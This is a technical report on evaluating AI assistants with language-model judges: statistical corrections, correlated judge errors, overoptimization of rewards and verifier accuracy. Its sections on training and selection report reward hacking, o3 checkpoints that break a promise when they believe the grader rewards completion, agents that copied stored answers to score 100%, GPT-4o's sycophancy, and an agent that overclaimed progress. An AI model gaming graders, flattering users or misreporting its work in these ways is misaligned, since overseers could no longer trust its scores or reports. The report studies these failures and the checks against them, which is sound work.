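Prediction-powered inference is a way to get more out of the same labels. Suppose that the judge accepts 80% of the 9,800 unlabeled answers. The basic method has three steps:

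1. Take the judge's pass rate on the unlabeled answers, 80%.
2. Measure its overstatement on the labeled ones. It accepted 157 of the 200, or 78.5%, and people accepted 70%, so it overstated by 8.5 points.
3. Subtract the overstatement from the pass rate, which gives 71.5%.

The calculation can also start from the human result of 70%. The judge accepted a slightly higher share of the unlabeled answers than of the labeled ones, which suggests that the labeled sample was a little worse than average. The method therefore adds the 1.5-point difference to the human result.

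A refinement called PPI++ adds only a fraction of that difference, chosen to minimize the variance. The fraction is larger when the judge's verdicts track the human labels more closely, and it is 0.67 in this example. Fiedler shows that the inverted pass-rate formula has the same form, but with a weight of 1 / (t − f), which is 1.82 here. Its interval is wide because this weight amplifies a difference that comes partly from chance.

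| Method | Weight on the judge's difference | Estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 70.0% | ±6.4 points |
| PPI++ | 0.67 | 71.0% | ±5.0 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 1 | 71.5% | ±5.4 points |
| Inverted pass-rate formula | 1.82 | 72.7% | ±8.3 points |

As a judge gets worse, the weight in PPI++ falls toward zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels, whereas the weight in the inverted formula keeps growing. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8.

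Prediction-powered inference needs labels from a random sample of the answers under test. Lee and colleagues point out that it becomes biased if the labeled set has a different share of good answers, for instance because the developer collected it earlier. The inverted formula still works in that case as long as t and f stay the same, but a new assistant can change t and f as well as the share of good answers.

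### The limit on label savings

In the example, PPI++ makes 200 labels about as informative as 320. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the assistant, no debiasing method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge scores.

The theorem assumes that:

- Human labels and the judge's verdicts are both yes or no.
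- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The method is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, and doesn't model which questions are harder.
- The judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the assistant's answers are good.

An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose an assistant gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. At best, the judge rejects all 100 bad answers and wrongly rejects 100 good ones. Every accepted answer is then good, but so are half of the rejected ones.

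The variance of the human labels is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Once the verdicts are known, only the labels for the rejected fifth of the answers remain uncertain. Their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the average over all answers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. More than half of the original variance remains, and only human labels can reduce it. Combining human labels with the verdicts is therefore at most as precise as using 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 times as many human labels alone.

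More generally, the proof implies a factor of at most 2p, which gets close to two only as the assistant nears perfection. Dorner and colleagues also showed that no other unbiased method could do better than the weighted form of prediction-powered inference, because it already reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates.

Actual savings are usually smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found that adding a judge was equivalent to more than doubling the number of human labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. In earlier work that they review, the gain rarely exceeded the equivalent of 50% more labels. High agreement with people doesn't guarantee any gain, and a judge that agrees with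 people on 85% of answers can misestimate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction.

The limit on savings rises if the judge is better at its task than the assistant is at its own. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the assistant, for instance, the maximum savings factor rises to four. A judge can have this advantage when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialized evaluator. Savings are therefore least likely when a new assistant outperforms every available judge, which is also when developers have the least experience with its mistakes.

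### Bounded error rates and early stopping

Some methods from 2026 work around the theorem's assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) accepts a little bias in return for less variance. The method finds the values of p, t and f that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable, while keeping t and f within ranges estimated from the labeled sample. With 24 acceptances among 60 bad answers, f would have to lie between roughly 33% and 47%.

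These are 75% ranges, so they will sometimes exclude the true rate, which biases the estimate. They help most when labels are scarce and an unrestricted method might produce an implausible error rate. Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than comparable methods. A version that first groups answers by the judge's confidence did up to about 30% better than the strongest alternative, about the same gain as collecting 40% more labels. Even in these best cases, the labeling bill stays in the same order of magnitude.

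*CELEUS* (2026) concerns when to stop labeling. A developer might check the confidence interval after each label and stop once it is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for this repeated checking, which gives the developer more chances to stop when the interval is misleading.

*CELEUS* keeps the guarantee with a procedure that resembles betting. For every possible value of the assistant's error rate, it starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against that value as results arrive. If the value is correct, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method discards values whose stake reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval. It also chooses which answers to evaluate next, favoring those where a cheap model's guess is likely to be wrong. It reached the target precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated answers than the comparison methods. This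 is consistent with Dorner and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem assumes random sampling and the comparison methods were also sequential.

The guarantee applies to whatever result is treated as correct, which in *CELEUS* can come from a person, an answer key or another judge. If it comes from a judge, the interval describes that judge's pass rate, and the score still includes the judge's leniency.

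Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify the judge instead. They calculate an upper limit on a safety judge's error rate from its errors on labeled data and the complexity of its fine-tuning. The certificate holds only while the assistant, its system prompt and the mix of user requests stay the same, so a new version of the assistant needs a new certificate. The certificate also limits the overall error rate rather than f. For example, if 3% of answers are harmful, a judge that calls every answer safe has an error rate of only 3%.

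### Sending uncertain cases to people

Human labels can also replace individual verdicts. The developer accepts the judge's verdict when its confidence is high and sends the other cases to a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested this with a cheap judge, JEV, which returns a probability for each possible verdict. It sent the uncertain cases to GPT-6 instead of people, so the results show how well confidence sorts the cases but don't measure how well people resolve them.

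On 1,610 pairs of answers, the system escalated 31% and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new, harder sets of tasks, where JEV was 14 points behind GPT-6, the system matched GPT-6's accuracy but had to escalate 74% of the 570 pairs. If humans reviewed the escalated pairs, they would have to make more than 400 judgments.

Setting the confidence threshold also requires local labels. About 100 labels and a cautious rule for choosing the threshold cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

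Escalating a judge's low-confidence verdicts doesn't catch the errors it is confident about. JEV's confidence predicted its errors less well when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. On long prose without a reference text, every judge in the study was close to guessing but still confident. The well-presented mistakes that escalation misses also inflate the pass rate.

In the first example, suppose people review the judge's verdicts on 1,000 answers but skip 80 of the 120 bad answers it wrongly accepted, because it was confident about them. They correct the other 40, along with all 35 good answers it wrongly rejected. The number of errors falls from 155 to 80, but the pass rate only falls from 78.5% to 78.0%, so the score overstates the assistant's quality almost as much as before. Labeling a random sample of the confident verdicts as well would reveal the overstatement.

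Dorner and colleagues also warn that leaving out uncertain cases can bias a comparison between assistants if the judge abstains more often on one assistant's answers than on the other's.

### Panels of judges and shared errors

A developer with few labels might add more judges instead and take a vote. The benefit depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. Take three judges that each accept 95% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If their errors are perfectly correlated, they always vote alike, and the panel is no better than one judge. If they err independently, all three accept a bad answer only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. For an assistant with 70% good answers, the results are:

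| | Three perfectly correlated judges | Three independent judges, majority vote | Three independent judges, unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted | 95.0% | 99.3% | 85.7% |
| Bad answers accepted | 40.0% | 35.2% | 6.4% |
| Share of accepted answers that are good | 84.7% | 86.8% | 96.9% |
| Reported pass rate | 78.5% | 80.1% | 61.9% |

Even with independent judges, the majority's pass rate is further from 70% than a single judge's, because the panel removes nearly all the wrong rejections but few of the wrong acceptances. The panel makes fewer mistakes overall, but it may still need human labels to correct its score.

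Real panels fall between the two extremes. A common measure of independence is the effective number of judges, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. It equals k when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct label for each item. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared to about 0.02% if they had been independent. Some of those errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, since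 Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent judges.

The panel was right on 72.0% of these items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a developer needs labels to find out which judge is best. Without labels, a panel still offers some protection against choosing a bad one.

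Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same among newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of a set of preference judgments, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8. But more independence didn't always mean better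 verdicts. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three leading models.

Shared errors can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew sets of 100 pairs of answers with ten votes on each. One side appeared significantly better in 79% of the sets when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they counted each pair once. A developer who pools the votes could announce an improvement that the evidence doesn't support.

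Smarter ways of combining votes recover little of the accuracy lost to correlation between judges. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating their error rates from the pattern of votes. The methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges. On 51 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, all nine judges were wrong, so there was no correct vote to give more weight to.

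## What happens when assistants are selected or trained on a flawed judge's scores

When a developer uses a judge's scores to choose between assistants or to train one, the judge's errors affect which assistant people get, as well as the measurements.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of an assistant that all have a true score of 70. The judge is unbiased, but its score for each version is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points, roughly the sampling error of a test with 230 answers. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the winner is expected to score about 74.6, which overstates its quality by 4.6 points. With 100 equally good versions, the expected winning score is 77.5. Decision analysts call this overestimate the optimizer's curse.

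Versions usually do differ, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much. If true scores and errors are independent and both follow normal distributions, and the errors average zero, a version that scores x has an expected true score of:

m + (x − m) · V / (V + N)

Here m is the average true score, V is the variance of the true scores, and N is the variance of the judge's errors. If true scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 4, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 3, then V / (V + N) is 16/25, so 64% of any lead over the average is expected to reflect true quality. The highest-scoring of ten versions would be expected to score 77.7 but have a true score of 74.9, so the developer has found a better version but overestimates how much better it is.

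When a developer picks the version of an assistant with the highest score, chance errors can inflate that score. Testing that version again on new questions and reporting only the new score removes this overstatement, because the chance errors don't repeat. Retesting doesn't remove a judge's tendency to score well-written mistakes too highly, so a developer who keeps picking the highest score will tend to pick versions whose mistakes the judge misses.

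### How training moves toward the judge's mistakes

Selection can only choose among answers the assistant already produces, whereas reinforcement learning changes which answers it produces. The assistant writes answers, the judge scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in the next round. If the judge gives high scores to one kind of bad answer, the assistant writes more answers of that kind, and the algorithm has more of them to reinforce. The judge's error rates that the developer measured before training then no longer apply, because the assistant now gives a different mix of answers. Raising a score in this way without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

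Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how quickly this happens, but human ratings for so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. Then they optimized an assistant against a small model and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell.

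They expressed the gain in the stand-in's score, R, as a function of how far the assistant had moved from its starting point. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. The fitted curves were:

- Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how strongly it later hurts. The curve for best-of-n selection peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), though its formula doesn't hold very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

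For best-of-n selection, KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so n has to grow exponentially to move the assistant far. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best choice of n is about 147. Picking from 1,000 answers loses only 5% of the maximum gain, and losing all of it would take about 24 million answers. Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, since each step starts from the assistant the previous step produced. But distances aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning has to move the assistant further for the same gain.

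Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for values up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data both gave better results. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, only had the same effect as stopping training early, although this may depend on the training settings.

Random noise can't explain the decline, because under the formula for noisy scores, a higher score always means a higher expected true score. The decline implies that the reward model consistently overrates some answers. How soon people would notice such a decline is less certain, since these experiments also used a reward model as the "truth."

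Later work showed that the decline doesn't require a separate reward model. Methods such as direct preference optimization train an assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods on summarizing Reddit posts. Quality, as GPT-4 judged it, again rose and then fell, and runs with loose limits on distance peaked after a quarter of the training data. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, though a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well.

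The two studies differ on whether an assistant's size affects overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that larger assistants overoptimized about as much as smaller ones, while Rafailov and colleagues found that a model with one billion parameters was much more prone to it than one with 6.9 billion. This may be because the newer methods Rafailov and colleagues studied make the assistant its own implicit reward model, so a larger assistant also means a larger reward model.

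### Safety judges as rewards

Those experiments concerned general quality, whereas *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained two small open assistants to be safer, using JEV, the cheap judge that returns probabilities. On harmful requests, the reward was one minus JEV's estimated probability that the answer was harmful.

Before training, they tested JEV on 267 answers that people had labeled harmful. It passed 30 of them as safe with at least 93% confidence, and it never flagged a harmless answer with that much confidence. Two other safety classifiers, LLaMA Guard 3 and WildGuard, missed 15 and 16 of those 30 answers. Each would have missed only three or four if its errors were independent of JEV's. An assistant could therefore earn a high reward for harmful answers of the kind that all these classifiers miss.

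The judge JEV confidently passed one in nine harmful answers, but its scores were still a useful training signal. Lee, Moon and colleagues used a separate classifier, Qwen3Guard, to estimate how often the assistant answered a harmful request with harmful content that JEV confidently passed. This rate fell in all 11 runs, from 1.48% to 0.54% in the main one. The harm that JEV caught usually fell faster, so JEV missed a growing share of what remained. For the assistant based on Llama, the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 28.7% to 4.0% in one run and to 15.3% in another.

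The form of the reward made a large difference. When the reward was a yes-or-no verdict from the same judge instead of a probability, confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points in two runs. The HarmBench success rate still fell to about 16%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have approved the result. One likely reason for the difference is that the algorithm learns by comparing eight answers to the same request. With yes-or-no verdicts, all eight got the same reward 92% of the time, so the algorithm could learn from few sets of answers, and each of those had an unusually large effect.

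Another experiment, which used WildGuard as the reward, shows how a test judge can miss the problem. Qwen3Guard's labels showed no increase in confidently passed harm, but those of a second reference model, gpt-oss-120b, showed that it doubled in one of two runs, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers behind this rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe.

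The evidence about the strongest judges is thinner. Two annotators labeled 200 answers from the end of training and concluded that ten answers that JEV had confidently passed were harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten. But the annotators' agreement was low (0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and they had not both judged any of the ten harmful before the final label. The ten answers were borderline, so they don't show that leading judges overlook obvious harm.

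### Learning what the grader wants

An assistant can also learn about the grader itself. An assistant that does whatever it expects the grader to reward behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They used checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

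Two copies of each checkpoint were trained further, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
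|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a set of coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences influenced the model more as training went on, while conflicts that didn't involve a grader changed its behavior about as much as before, so the late checkpoint hadn't simply become more suggestible. The trend varied from test to test and comes from a single training run of a model without the safety training that a released one would get. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. The grader's supposed preferences shifted its behavior by 86 points on average, compared to 33 for the unmodified model.

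Even an accurate judge's scores are then weak evidence of how the assistant will behave when it expects no grader or a different one, as is also the case with assistants that suspect they are being tested.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests can fail to catch a harmful change to the reward, as happened with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

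The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI gave no results from retraining the model without the thumbs data, so it is unknown how much that data contributed.

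OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, had shown no general problem with the new model's behavior, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy, and the A/B tests didn't measure it in enough detail. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI weighed this against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

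OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to testers' impressions. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even when the A/B tests looked good.

The update trained the model to earn good thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users, which OpenAI also lists among the metrics it uses in A/B tests. A model that learned to please users at the expense of good advice would therefore probably do well on that part of the test.

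### When one judge both trains and grades

The same thing happens when a developer uses a judge as the reward and then again for the final evaluation. Suppose training leaves the share of good answers at 70% but raises the share of bad answers that the judge accepts from 40% to 80%. Its pass rate rises from 78.5% to 90.5%. A separate judge that kept the original error rates would still pass 78.5% of answers. If that judge also accepted half of the newly accepted bad answers, it would pass 84.5%, an apparent gain of six points even though the share of good answers had not changed.

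A different test judge therefore helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the training judge's, and the studies of panels found that judges often make the same mistakes. A developer can check for this before training by running both judges on human-labeled answers and counting how many of the training judge's misses the test judge repeats. In the JEV study, this check would have given a reason not to rely on either LLaMA Guard 3 or WildGuard. The check can't reveal mistakes that appear only after training has changed the answers, so developers still need some new human labels afterward.

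*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how this loss of independence can affect an entire field. Developers of search systems build language-model judges into their products to reorder results or filter training data. A judge may agree well with people when researchers first validate it, but as more developers build it into their systems, its rankings increasingly measure how closely each system imitates it. As an extreme example, if researchers defined the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, an old keyword-search method, BM25 would get a perfect score.

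According to the article, these systems do improve, since human assessors also prefer their results, but a judge's validation shouldn't be treated as permanent. Panels and secret prompts offer little lasting protection, it argues, because developers can build anything that works in an evaluator into their own systems. It recommends collecting new human judgments of the current systems in every round. The flawed signal in the GPT-4o case came from people, which suggests that human judgments aren't independent either if they reflect the same quick approval that the developer trained for.

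Some systems go further and revise their own evaluation criteria. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) in which an agent's skills and the metrics for judging them evolved together. When the researchers removed the evaluation anchors, a metric for generated reports passed almost every case, so it could hardly separate good reports from bad. But a separate score for the skills improved, and a developer who looked only at that score would have seen nothing wrong.

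An anchor is a fixed set of cases with known answers. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) uses one to decide whether a new evaluator may replace an old one. Both evaluators must score the same held-out cases, which have objective or human labels. Anchors can also show whether a change in scores comes from the judge or the assistant. In *Who Drifted* (2026), the current judge regularly rescores old items whose human labels never change. If those scores move, the judge has changed, whereas a change in the assistant affects only the scores of new items.

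Without any outside measurement, an agent's verdict on its own work can be worthless. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an agent that claimed in all 54 work cycles that its change would raise conversion, the share of a website's visitors who take a desired action. The measured effect was zero or negative in 56% of the cycles. A rule that accepted changes based on the agent's claims accepted every change it received.

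### Revising answers on a judge's advice

A judge can also do damage without any training, when an assistant revises its answers in response to the judge's criticism. Kumar and colleagues tested this with requests from IFEval, which contain requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit. The assistant revised each of 1,080 answers once, and together these answers had to meet 1,664 requirements. One judge saw the answer but not the request.

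| What the assistant received | Requirements met after revision |
|---|---|
| No revision | 84% |
| Criticism from a judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, without criticism | 87% |
| Criticism from a judge that also saw the request | 88% |
| An exact list of the unmet requirements | 90% |

The uninformed criticism led the assistant to fix 90 unmet requirements but break 331 it had met. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those, and the assistant broke the other 146 while editing something else. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the process on a sample of 300 answers, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 68.3% over three rounds.

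A deployed judge would normally see the user's request, so hiding all of it is an unusually harsh test. But many requirements come from a system prompt that the judge may not receive. When Kumar and colleagues showed the judge the request with only the requirements removed, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. The harm also depends on the task. On school-level math problems, simply telling the assistant to revise did more damage than the uninformed judge, cutting the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%. This may be because the assistant had no new information and changed answers that were already right.

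### Giving deterministic checks the last word

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems that automatically rewrote AI agents' prompts, mostly for contract review, and kept the highest-scoring versions. In one case, the optimizer learned that a judge favored certain terms and added an instruction to the agent's prompt to begin every explanation with them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not improve.

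In another example, agents with access to files found the expected answers in saved results from earlier runs and scored 100% on 47 cases, compared with 68.1% without that access. One badly written case revealed the cheating because it required the agent to report an ordinary period as a serious violation, which no honest reviewer would do.

Four rounds of changes to the judge's scoring criteria for code quality did little to improve its exact agreement with the reference scores, which stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. Agreement rose to 51.9% when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score. Most of the reference scores came from a model that Wahi had tuned to match expert ratings, so this increase only partly reflects better agreement with people.

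Wahi's proposal is to treat the judge as an adviser and let deterministic checks, which follow fixed rules, make the final decision. A change to a prompt goes through these steps:

1. A program rejects the change if it makes too many edits, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format.
2. A judge called the Teacher reviews the change. It can reject a change that passed the program, but it can't rescue one that failed.
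3. The system applies the change and reruns the tests, then reverses it if the pass rate has fallen.

Agents have no access to stored answers, and the system holds out some test cases from the start. It also includes canary cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

In about 50 rounds of optimization, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. Six involved changes that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that a judge's opinion of a change can't replace testing it. The total is weaker evidence for the whole design. Two rejections happened because the optimizer's instructions allowed more examples than the program did. Another of the 13 involved a change that deleted a judge's scoring criteria, and Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit had caught it. Wahi also didn't run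 the same optimization without the checks for comparison.

The main gap, which Wahi admits, is that the Teacher is also a language-model judge, and it reads text that an optimizer wrote to pass its review. The optimizer gets up to three attempts and receives the Teacher's objections after each, so it can learn what this particular judge will accept. Three of the 11 kinds of failure in Wahi's catalog have no deterministic remedy. For example, one judge marked an agent wrong for reporting an illegal 36-month contract term instead of a stray semicolon, and no fixed rule can rank the seriousness of every possible defect. In the tests with free-form contract answers, a judge also decides whether each case passes, so the final check applies a fixed rule to two pass rates that both come from a judge.

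Fixed rules can also be wrong. When the optimizer deleted the scoring criteria from the judge's prompt, the judge's replies became unreadable, and the scoring program silently gave every codebase 3 out of 5. Those scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimizer selected the broken prompt.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends testing for such flaws by scoring an agent that does nothing. In its example, an agent had to convert database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. One metric compared the outputs of the original and converted code and counted two empty results as a perfect match. The original code produced nothing in 11 of the first 20 cases, so an empty conversion scored very well. It beat the real agent on every headline metric published up to that point. Under the paper's rule,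 developers may optimize an agent against a metric only if a working agent scores higher on it than one that does nothing.

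## How an accurate evaluator speeds up the development of capabilities

Developers can make an assistant more skilled by training it on an accurate evaluator's scores, without waiting for human raters. If the evaluator is flawed, training moves the assistant toward the evaluator's mistakes instead. The argument about misuse depends on this link between a better evaluator and a more capable assistant.

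### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished one. Other tasks are the reverse: it takes a moment to propose a new diet and years to find out whether it works. According to his verifier's law, the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

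- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A developer can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the solution's real quality.
- The check can rank solutions to the same problem, and not just pass or fail them.

People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or tests in advance. Much of the work of building an evaluator is this kind of preparation.

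The law is better treated as a conjecture. Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also points out that benchmarks with slow, noisy or disputed checks would struggle to become popular, so there are few of them for comparison. The law also gives no units for "proportional", and its defenders could say that any task AI fails at isn't "possible to solve". A more informative test is to keep the assistant fixed, change only the evaluator, and compare the results. Developers use scores to make AI systems more capable in four main ways, and the evaluator's effect differs between them.

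### Best-of-n selection

If an assistant succeeds at a task 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A perfect verifier choosing among those attempts would always pick a successful one if there was one.

If a verifier accepts 90% of good answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of bad ones (f = 0.10), then out of 1,000 attempts it accepts 45 of the 50 good ones and 95 of the 950 bad ones, so only 32% of the accepted answers are good. If f falls to 0.01, it still accepts 45 good answers but only 9 or 10 bad ones, and the share of good answers rises to 83% without any change to the assistant.

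Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, combines the two calculations. If the system picks at random among the accepted answers, its chance of returning a good one is:

(p·t / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

As before, p is the share of good attempts, s is the pass rate and n is the number of attempts. The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are good, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts anything. For the 5% assistant, the formula gives:

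| Attempts | f = 0.10 | f = 0.01 | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 20% | 23% |
| 20 | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| 100 | 32% | 82% | 99% |

The more accurate verifier raises the success rate by only three percentage points with five attempts, but by 50 with 100 attempts. Nine attempts with it succeed slightly more often than any number of attempts with the less accurate verifier, whose success rate can never exceed 32%. An accurate evaluator therefore helps most when a developer can make many attempts.

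These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that every task is equally hard. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Evaluators also tend to fail on the same answers. In a related test, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

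*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the share of tasks on which the assistant produced a correct answer but the system failed to pick it. With enough attempts, the Llama model's answers included a correct one for 98% of the MATH problems, but the most common answer was correct only about 43% of the time. Combining votes with scores can help. In *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025), adding up the scores of matching answers worked better than taking the single highest-scoring answer when there were at least eight attempts.

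### Filtering training data

Selection requires n attempts at every task. A developer can instead train the assistant to imitate the accepted answers, so that it succeeds more often on the first attempt. If the assistant that succeeds 5% of the time makes 10,000 attempts, each verifier accepts 450 correct answers for the training data. The less accurate verifier also lets in 950 incorrect answers, compared with 95 for the more accurate one.

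Filtering finds no good examples for tasks the assistant never solves, and the resulting collection contains too many easy tasks. A few bad examples can also do lasting damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which Khalifa and colleagues trained six models to imitate worked solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two models began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Filtering the examples by whether they actually solved the task, instead of by their score, removed the problem.

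### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the bad attempts as well, because the algorithm favors attempts that score above the average for the same task. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how fast the share of good answers should grow in a simplified model of a common algorithm, GRPO:

speed = η · (t − f) · p²(1 − p)² / √(s(1 − s))

Here η is the learning rate, the size of each training step. The assistant improves if t − f is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. This difference also determines how well a developer can correct a judge's score.

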